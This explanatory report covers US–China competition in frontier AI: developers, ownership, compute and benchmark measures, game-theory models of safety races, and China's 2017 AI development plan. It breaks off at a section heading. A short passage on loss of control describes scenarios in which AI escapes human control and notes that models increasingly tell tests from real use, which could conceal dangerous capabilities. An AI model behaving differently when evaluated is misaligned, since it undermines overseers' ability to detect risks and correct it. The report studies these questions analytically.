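# US–China competition in frontier AI and the control of advanced AI systems

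## The two countries' AI developers and what it means to control advanced AI

The United States and China compete to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and nearly all the organisations able to build one are based in the two countries. These models are usually called frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at a given date. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions in chemistry, whereas older AI systems did one job each. A model stops being a frontier model once newer ones are well ahead of it. Each government treats the other's progress as a reason not to slow down. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, says the contest will shape the balance of power for decades and places several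 organisations in each country near the frontier.

### What a frontier model takes

A model of this kind is roughly a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. The developer (a company or institute that trains its own large models) runs huge amounts of text, images and other data through the model, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error so that its predictions gradually improve. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, work through long problems and refuse certain requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from this later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, rather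 than from size alone.

A developer therefore needs compute (the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, used to train and run models), as well as data, researchers and a great deal of money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Staying at the frontier costs more, because a company has to train its next model while it serves customers with the last. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, reports in *Leading AI companies* that the American developer Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

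Few countries can supply all of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone holds the equivalent of about five million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. China has far fewer chips, partly because US export controls require a licence to sell or provide certain chips, tools or computing services to China. It is much stronger in AI talent. Fortune (2026) reported in June that China trains one and a half to two times as many PhDs in AI-relevant fields as the United States. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that in 2022 Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

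In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the commentator Dror Poleg added up the estimated training compute of frontier models by country and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. His chart covers the models in one Epoch AI database, so it doesn't include every model in development. Developers in other countries also build general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists models from Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, and the Swiss model Apertus, among others.

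### The main developers and who owns them

| Developer | Country | Best-known models | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Private company |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | On the Nasdaq exchange since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini | Alphabet, a listed company |
| Meta | United States | Muse, earlier Llama | Listed company |
| xAI | United States | Grok | SpaceX, a listed company since June 2026 |
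| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Listed company |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao | Private company |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V and R series | Founder Liang Wenfeng, with outside investors since 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Start-up with venture capital |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM | Listed in Hong Kong |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong |

Epoch AI identified the six Chinese developers as among the most notable when it studied Chinese job postings. Tencent, Baidu and the food-delivery company Meituan also train large models.

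The American developers rely on private capital, much of it from companies that also sell them chips and computing services. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it had to disclose its finances for its stock-market listing. The listing raised over $107 billion, including $26 billion from a private placement with AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Amazon owns nearly 15% of the shares and Google around 13%, according to filings cited in Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Owning shares in Anthropic confers little power. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that a special share gives the seven co-founders, who hold about 10%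 of the company, 50.1% of the vote, and that a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. OpenAI, which is still private, must give Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang, has similar control over his company. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, citing people familiar with the deal, reports that he held nearly 90% of DeepSeek before it first took outside money in 2026, and that he put in about $3 billion of the $7.4 billion himself. Most other backers had to invest through a partnership that he manages, but China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested directly. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the fund put in only around $150 million, about 2% of the round,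 yet was the only outside investor to keep voting rights. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that a further round of nearly $16 billion followed in October, with some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. The state neither founded nor runs DeepSeek, contrary to the common picture of Chinese developers as arms of the state, though a shareholder list is a poor guide to how much influence a government has over a company that depends on its permissions.

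The two groups also release their models differently. Most of the top American models are closed, meaning that customers pay to use them over the internet and never receive the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Chan says they do this to encourage adoption, since users pay little or nothing for the models and can run them on their own machines. The American approach has earned far more direct revenue.

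### Four yardsticks of relative position

Whether one country is ahead, and by how much, depends on the measure. Journalists and officials most often quote a lag in months, which is how much earlier an American model first reached a Chinese model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one number, and on that index Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. The same lag can represent different gaps in scores, depending on the speed of progress. If the best score rises ten points a year, a country six months behind is five points behind, but if progress is twice as fast, it is ten points behind. The method also misses models that developers keep to themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict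 how useful or dangerous a model is in practice.

Share of compute avoids the trouble with tests, because chips show up in sales figures and customs records, but the result depends on how the chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Counting by owner instead, Epoch AI put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The ownership figure omits smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China as lower bounds because the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

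Compute is also an imperfect measure of the race at the frontier because national totals combine the chips that train the best models with chips used for other work. Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. The totals don't reflect how well engineers use their chips either. Chinese developers, short of chips, have put unusual effort into designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, which reduces the computation needed for an answer.

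The American advantage looks largest when measured by investment. Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. But a dollar buys more in China, where an AI engineer earns about $57,000 a year, according to Fortune. Totals of private investment also leave out public money, and Chinese companies receive a good deal of it through government guidance funds, which use state seed money to take stakes in firms and seek private co-investors. The American totals have problems too. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, but only $69.8 billion of that falls due within a year, so counting announcements would produce a very different total from counting spending. When a chipmaker invests in a developer that then buys its chips, the same money can be counted as investment in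 one place and revenue in another.

The last common yardstick is use, where the leader can depend on the data chosen. Fortune (2026) reported that at one point in mid-July 2026, the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers reach many companies' models through one interface, were all Chinese. Chinese models also lead in downloads on Hugging Face, the main library of open models, according to Chan. US companies lead in revenue. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. These figures are compatible because each measures use imperfectly. A download is free and may never lead to any work, OpenRouter records only the traffic that passes through it, and revenue understates the use of cheap or free models.

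Chan doubts that the two countries are pursuing the same goal. In his account, Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through factories, hospitals and public services rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match or beat people at all kinds of tasks). If he is right, Beijing judges progress mainly by how much AI is used, and a lag of some months on benchmarks matters less there than American commentators suppose. Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about general intelligence, so his account fits the Chinese government better than the companies.

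### Two meanings of control

A developer or state controls its AI system when its people can correct it, restrain it and shut it down. Loss of control occurs when nobody can do so any longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judges that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also notes that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed.

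On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a promise about this kind of control. He said the company would take as long as necessary over training and release to be confident that its systems "will remain under human control" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The promise covers only Anthropic, which decides for itself how much confidence is enough.

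The other meaning of control is that a state decides who may build an advanced system. States try to do this abroad through export controls on chips, since a developer without chips cannot train a frontier model. A government has more options at home. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, so a rule covering a handful of cloud companies would affect both developers.

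Neither sort of control guarantees the other. A government could decide exactly which companies train frontier models even if none of them could reliably stop a model it had built. A developer could also have full control of its own model while a rival abroad trains a dangerous one. Publishing a model's weights weakens both sorts of control. The developer cannot recall the model, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and a government that wants to limit who has advanced AI can do little about copies already on private machines.

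### Three levels of joint control

Joint control is control of advanced AI that both governments decide on and maintain together. It can be divided into three levels of depth. The examples are hypothetical.

1. Shared rules for separate systems: both governments require their developers to keep a tested way of shutting down every frontier model.
2. Mutual inspection: American inspectors check the records of chip use in a Chinese data centre, and Chinese inspectors do the same in an American one.
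3. One system directed by both governments: a single model runs in a jointly staffed facility and takes no new instructions unless Washington and Beijing both approve them.

Shared rules would require the least of the two governments. Each would keep its own developers and systems, and they would need to agree only on some limits, but neither could be sure that the other was respecting them. Mutual inspection would address that doubt, but an inspector who can confirm what a data centre is training may also learn how it is being trained. A jointly directed system would go furthest, but it would end the fear of a rival's system only if no rival system remained. The two governments would also have to agree in advance on what the system should do where they want different things, for example when a user asks it about Taiwan. A rule about shutdown procedures requires no such agreement, so disagreement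 over values may prevent a jointly directed system but barely affect shared rules.

This raises three questions. How did state investment, especially the AI development plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017, affect the relative position of the two countries' developers? Do divergent values make joint control of advanced AI hard, and if so, at which level? Which forms of governance remain possible while both governments keep competing?

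## 2013–2026: Models of a race between rivals with different values

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical form to the idea that rivalry makes AI less safe. It models a race between teams that can each build a powerful AI sooner by taking fewer precautions. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University issued the paper, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The paper predates the frontier models people now apply it to, and it mentions neither the United States nor China. Applying it to the two countries means assuming that each acts as a single team, although each has several developers that compete with one another.

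### Safety at the price of speed

Each team in the model has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s, so a winner with s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

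A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds safely, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much worse a team considers a rival's safe success than its own. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out teams hostile enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

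Divergent values enter the model only through enmity, e, which measures how much worse a government rates its rival's safe win than its own, as a fraction of how much worse it rates a disaster. Two governments with identical values would still have high enmity if each wanted military dominance for itself. A government can also detest its rival's values and have low enmity, if it rates a disaster as far worse than the rival's win. Suppose Washington rates its own safe win at 100, a safe Chinese win at −100 and a disaster at −900. The Chinese win is 200 points worse than its own and the disaster is 1,000 points worse, so e is 0.2. If it rated the disaster at only −100, e would be 1.

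The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that safety reduces speed. One reason to accept it, given by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) in *Against racing to AGI*, is that a race shortens the time researchers have to study systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them. Each increase in safety need not reduce speed by the same amount, though the model assumes it does.

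### Two rivals and a known lead

Suppose there are two teams, both know how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the laggard must set its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way gives the laggard a payoff of about s − Δ, since this is the chance that its system works. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's system works times the value of a rival's success. The laggard therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

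s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so in the safest stable outcome its safety level is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same expression for the leader's safety when all teams know each other's capabilities.

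With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, for a payoff of 0.3. If it stays behind, its payoff is 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. The table gives the risk of disaster for this lead and for a lead half as large.

| Enmity | Leader's safety, lead 0.2 | Risk of disaster | Leader's safety, lead 0.1 | Risk of disaster |
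|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

These are the best cases. A laggard that expects to lose has no stake in its own precautions, and if it drops them, the leader must keep its own at 0.2 to stay ahead, even at an enmity of 0.4. That outcome is also stable, but both sides do worse in it, because a laggard with enmity below 1 also benefits when the leader is careful.

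A subsidy that helps the laggard catch up therefore makes the winner less safe, and so does a growing divergence in values if it raises enmity. The same subsidy paid to the leader would make the winner safer, so the model is not a case against state investment in general. Because safety depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity, a government that tries to hold its rival back may not make the winner any safer. If the attempt widens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but the resentment it causes raises enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, safety stays at 0.5.

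All this depends on the leader using its lead for safety. In the model, the leader has no other use for its lead, because there is only one prize and it is already certain to win. A real developer could use a spare six months to extend its lead or win customers.

### What rivals know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows the capability of all teams. The model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and teams gain little by skipping safety precautions. When µ is close to 0, taking risks is nearly the only way to win, and every team abandons precautions.

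For two teams and µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Skimping on safety would then slightly raise a team's chance of winning, but it would add risk in all the cases where the team would have won anyway. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take more risks because they would rarely win otherwise. When they know every team's capability, the danger comes from close races, in which a slightly weaker rival can force the leader to skimp on safety. Which of these last two cases is more dangerous depends on enmity and µ. If enmity is 1 and µ is above 1, it is safer for teams to know only their own capability.

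American and Chinese developers know a good deal about each other's released models from benchmarks and published weights, but much less about unreleased ones. Their situation falls somewhere between the last two columns.

More teams usually mean more danger. With nobody's capability known and both enmity and µ at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At µ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because the best of five teams is seldom weak. The number of teams in the US–China case is uncertain. There are two if the governments set the level of precautions, but if the eleven leading developers each decide for themselves, the risk is 91% under the same assumptions as the first example. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging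 groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, and suggested that sharing technology, joint projects and common aims could reduce enmity.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In the 2013 model, someone always builds the AI. Later researchers asked whether two states could both refrain from building it, and the answer depends on which of two game-theory models fits their situation.

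In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. A promise to hold back would not hold, since each side would break it even if it were sure the other would keep it. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or coordination game, each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other does. Mutual restraint is stable once it exists, but a state will race if it doubts that the other will hold back.

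Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, found a single condition that separates a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma. In their model, each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates and neglects risk. The first to reach artificial general intelligence gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerated. When only one accelerates, the cautious country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average but loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so the type of game depends on whether the two governments put c above or below 2.

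The report assumes that one reckless country is enough to inflict the full harm, c, on both. If its rival is already accelerating, a country adds no danger by accelerating too, so c doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this logic much further. In its model, the winner and loser suffer the catastrophe equally, so the players race however large the catastrophe is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also arrives at a prisoner's dilemma, but its result follows almost directly from its assumption that states value relative capability above safety. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that cooperation could become possible once the game includes risks that accumulate over time.

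In *The Manhattan Trap*, the best-known case for the trust dilemma, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions usually made by people who want the United States to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything). The first is that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make the race self-defeating. If the advantage would be decisive, a nuclear-armed rival about to lose has reason to attack the leader's data centres before the system is finished. The advantage would also have to come from a very sudden jump in capability, since otherwise rivals could keep up. A sudden jump leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Even a system under full control would give the few people who command it a decisive advantage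 over everyone else in their own country, which in the United States would threaten the democracy that the race is meant to protect.

If both governments see these dangers, each prefers mutual restraint to winning. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a mutual race. Their table swaps the two payoffs for one-sided racing. In the order that fits their text, a lone racer gets 2 and the state that held back gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice for a state that puts the chance of the other's restraint above one in nine, which is why they think even imperfect verification would be enough. But this threshold depends on the payoffs chosen, and would rise to one in two if a lone racer got 9 instead of 2.

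They also give an example that weakens their optimistic case. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. A government that cares above all about its own survival, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction (an enmity of 1 in the 2013 model), will build one. If trust is low enough, neither a preference for mutual restraint nor a correct view of the danger prevents the race.

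The effect of enmity on a trust dilemma is easiest to see in a simpler version. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives each side 0 if nobody builds. Whoever builds first wins W with probability 1 − q and causes a disaster costing D with probability q. If the rival holds back, holding back too is better when q is greater than W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on how bad losing to the rival would be, because a side can't lose to a rival that isn't building.

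How bad it is to lose still affects how much trust is required. In one example, the risk of disaster is 20% and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a government should hold back when it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that the other will too. If losing is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 62%. So in this game a stable agreement is still possible between hostile governments, but each must have more confidence in the other before it joins.

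### Four outcomes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, combined the two approaches. Each of two states either pauses, with s = 1, or races, with s = 0.85, so that a state which wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Four quantities decide which choice is better:

- the capability gap, Δ, by which the frontrunner leads;
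- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all);
- the cost of losing control, C, where 1 is the value of a safe win;
- the uncertainty, σ, which sets how far chance can overturn a lead.

Depending on these, the states end up in one of four situations. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race, as in the trust dilemma. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The paper's formulas give the following boundaries for a winner-takes-all contest with σ = 0.1.

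| Cost of losing control, no gap | Result | Cost of losing control, gap of 0.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Preemption | Below 1.4 | Preemption |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Trust | 1.4 to 3.6 | Subversion |
| Above 8.9 | Safe Harmony | Above 3.6 | Safe Harmony |

A lead has mixed effects here, whereas in the 2013 model it only helped. Once the cost passes 1.4, a frontrunner is better off pausing even if its rival races, and it still wins 62% of the time. But the laggard keeps racing until the cost reaches 3.6, even at costs where two equal rivals could have agreed to pause. Above 3.6, the lead helps again, because the frontrunner pauses whether or not it trusts the laggard, and the laggard's best reply is to pause as well.

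More uncertainty makes pausing more attractive. With no gap and σ = 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. At σ = 0.2, that chance rises only to 68%, and the boundaries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds it, and σ affects only which one. Even when both pause, one of them still builds it, with total safety, so the model's "moratorium" is closer to an agreement to proceed slowly and carefully than to a ban.

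Roussel and colleagues attribute the two new situations, Trust and Subversion, partly to their choice to let a catastrophe be worse than defeat. The 2013 model already allowed this, since any enmity below 1 means a team prefers the rival's safe win to a disaster. On that model's scale, their winner's advantage (W) and cost of lost control (C) combine into a single enmity value, e = W/(1 + C). In the winner-takes-all contest between equals, a mutual pause becomes stable when enmity falls below about 0.39. Below about 0.10, pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does.

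The models reach different results because they give each state different choices. In the 2013 model, two equal rivals with any enmity can keep cutting safety slightly below each other's level until none remains. In the 2026 model, the smallest cut brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, and chance makes the resulting advantage less certain. Roussel and colleagues defend the all-or-nothing choice as closer to how governments decide. That is plausible for a formal moratorium, but a developer can easily make smaller cuts, such as shortening its safety tests by a week.

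The evidence for the 15% is thin. Roussel and colleagues take it from surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The same number also sets how much speed a racing state gains, so changing it can move the model's thresholds in opposite directions. With no gap and σ = 0.1, lowering it to 5% raises the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable from 1.6 to 2.9, but lowers the cost at which Safe Harmony begins from 8.9 to 5.2.

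### Rivals who can respond

In the models so far, each side usually chooses once, but governments and developers keep revising their plans and can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with two profit-seeking firms, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can speed up or pause at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster, which grows or stays the same as the gap widens.

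If the risk is low, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because each earns more by racing, whatever the other does. If the risk is high, the leader prefers to slow down even if its rival never does, so racing without pause is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of risk, both a race and a safe pace are stable. With a constant risk, the minimum risk at which the firms can sustain a safe pace falls as each firm's progress does more damage to the other's profits, even though such damage might be expected to intensify the race. This happens because two racing firms that stay level cancel out much of each other's gain, so they gain less from racing.

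Information also has the opposite effect in the later model. In the 2013 model, knowing how close the race was made it more dangerous, because a team could respond only by cutting its own safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can respond to each other over time, so knowledge also lets them punish cheating, and the prospect of punishment discourages it. Firms can hide new capabilities for a time before release. In the middle range of risk, a safe pace survives only if this delay is short, since a firm that cheats can otherwise build up a lead before the other notices. The later result fits the US–China case better on this point, because neither government makes a single, final choice about safety, but a safe pace still depends on each side noticing the other's progress in time.

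Abraham and colleagues also consider a repeated version of the game, in which the two countries choose whether to accelerate in each round until one reaches general intelligence. Cooperation can then last, even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, as long as general intelligence is unlikely to arrive in any one round and both countries do better until then by developing at the baseline pace than by both accelerating. A government that expects general intelligence next year therefore has much less reason to cooperate than one that expects it in twenty years.

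### Quantities nobody can measure

The lead is harder to observe than it looks, because the models don't measure it in months or benchmark points. In the 2013 model, the lead (Δ) is the share of full precautions that a leader could take and still finish level with its rival. China's average lag on Epoch AI's index is seven months. If full precautions would delay a developer by 14 months, Δ is 0.5, which is enough for total safety at an enmity of 0.4. If they would take 35 months, Δ is 0.2, and the risk of disaster at the same enmity is 50%. Nobody knows how long full precautions would take, or whether they are possible at any speed.

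Enmity and the perceived harm of losing control are even harder to estimate because they describe how leaders rank outcomes that have never happened. Public statements are weak evidence of these rankings. A government that wants its rival to slow down has reason to emphasize the danger whatever it believes, and one that wants concessions in return for restraint has reason to understate it. Enmity can also be high even if the two countries' values don't really diverge.

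Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, with more than 30,000 signatures, polls in which about 60% of Americans supported such a pause or saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments founded from 2023 onwards. These examples show that concern spread among researchers and voters and that some governments acted on it, but they are little evidence of whether any leader would give up a lead because of it. None of the polls covers China. In the model, both states must consider the cost high, so more alarm in Washington alone could produce Subversion, with the United States pausing while China catches up.

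## 2017–2020: What China's AI plan ordered and how the money flowed

In July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government was trying to raise China's AI capability, which the race models take as given. The plan set no budget, so ministries, cities and state-backed funds had to find the money afterwards, and its effect depended on how they responded.

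### Why the plan came in 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the Chinese board game Go. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on the 2017 plan called the match a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The Obama White House published a strategy for federal AI research in October 2016, and Ding found evidence that China used American strategy in particular as a reference point for its own.

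Much of the plan predated both events. The Ministry of Science and Technology had long funded AI-related research through two national programmes, one for basic and one for applied science. In May 2016 four agencies issued the "Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan, which aimed for an AI market worth hundreds of billions of yuan. A five-year plan for strategic industries then ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks, and in February 2017 officials added it to a list of 15 science "megaprojects", which come with substantial funding. Ding thinks the real change from earlier support was that AI had become an explicit long-term priority with significant funding.

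Earlier technology drives gave reason to doubt the AI plan. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) noted in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that the government had mobilised in a similar way for the "internet of things" in 2008 and "big data" in 2013, and that both efforts appeared to have petered out.

### Three steps to 2030

The State Council divided the work into three steps. The table gives the targets from the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese digital policy.

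| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI security |
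| 2030 | World-leading overall | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws and norms |

The sums are targets for industrial output, not government spending. Ding converts the 2030 target for the core industry to about $151 billion. Comparing the 2020 target with a market-research firm's estimate for 2017, he found that the industry would have to grow tenfold in three years. After 2020, when public money would have had more time to produce results, the targets require growth of only 20% to 22% a year.

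Officials had some room to meet these targets by relabelling companies. The core industry roughly covers companies whose AI technology can serve any sector, while related industries apply it to products such as cars and robots. Ding describes the line between them as fuzzy, and Triolo and Goodrich noted that some mature companies had already reclassified themselves as AI firms. The technological goals are even harder to check, since the State Council set no test for terms such as "world-leading".

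Chinese researchers ranked second in the world in published papers and patents, and in its plan, the State Council claimed a lead in voice and visual recognition. But it acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. Triolo and Goodrich agreed. They counted fewer than a dozen Chinese universities with advanced AI programmes, against many dozens in the United States, and found that China's large technology companies ran their AI on foreign chips.

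The plan also covers safety and ethics. The State Council wanted AI to remain "safe, reliable, and controllable", and called for holding designers accountable, penalizing companies that abuse data, and testing systems for risk and interpretability (whether people can understand why a system acts as it does). It told officials to focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It also promised to work with other countries on shared problems, including "robot alienation", which may be close to what is now called loss of control.

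The State Council's plan also called for AI to forecast threats to social stability and track changes in public psychology, and for the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. The plan's safety passages put no specific limits on these uses. People outside government disagreed about regulation. Ding describes a book from the research institute of the internet company Tencent that called for strong regulation of AI, but other leading figures in Chinese AI dismissed such calls.

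### How ministries and cities carried it out

Under the plan's funding section, officials were to use existing budgets and attract private capital. The government would guide investment, and the market would play the dominant role. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which controls most central research funding, led an implementation office with 15 other agencies. It also set up an advisory committee of 27 people, five of them from companies. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, could give grants directly to firms.

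The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology followed in December 2017 with a three-year action plan (available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*) that set benchmarks for products such as connected cars and service robots. According to Ding, the ministry brought together 30 leading companies to develop the benchmarks, so some of the firms the government wanted to guide helped choose their own targets.

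The planning commission published its own list of 14 AI projects to support in 2018. Six involved facial recognition, voice recognition or computer vision. Others included a chip from the start-up Cambricon, drones from DJI, and City Brain, the internet company Alibaba's system for managing cities. Triolo and Goodrich could not establish how much money the companies would receive, and thought most of them already had ample venture capital. They wrote that Alibaba would almost certainly have invested in the technology without any support.

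Local governments responded quickly, though with very different amounts of money. A development zone in Wuhan set aside 200 million yuan a year for recruitment and innovation. Beijing announced an AI park in an outlying district, apparently without major resources. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan, and later announced a $15 billion one. The State Council had also asked for local trials that other places could copy, and from 2019 the science ministry designated AI pilot zones, starting with Beijing.

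In November 2017 the government named four companies to a "national team", each of which would build an open platform for other firms to use:

- Alibaba for smart cities;
- Baidu for autonomous vehicles;
- Tencent for medical imaging;
- iFlytek for voice recognition.

All four were already working in these fields. Triolo and Goodrich thought officials were keen to take credit for projects the companies had started themselves.

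They expected public procurement to help the industry more than grants or titles would. Police forces were already installing facial recognition across the country, and many cities were preparing to buy smart-city systems. A government customer gives a company revenue and a working installation to show other buyers. City Brain had a customer in Malaysia by January 2018.

### One yuan on its way to a firm

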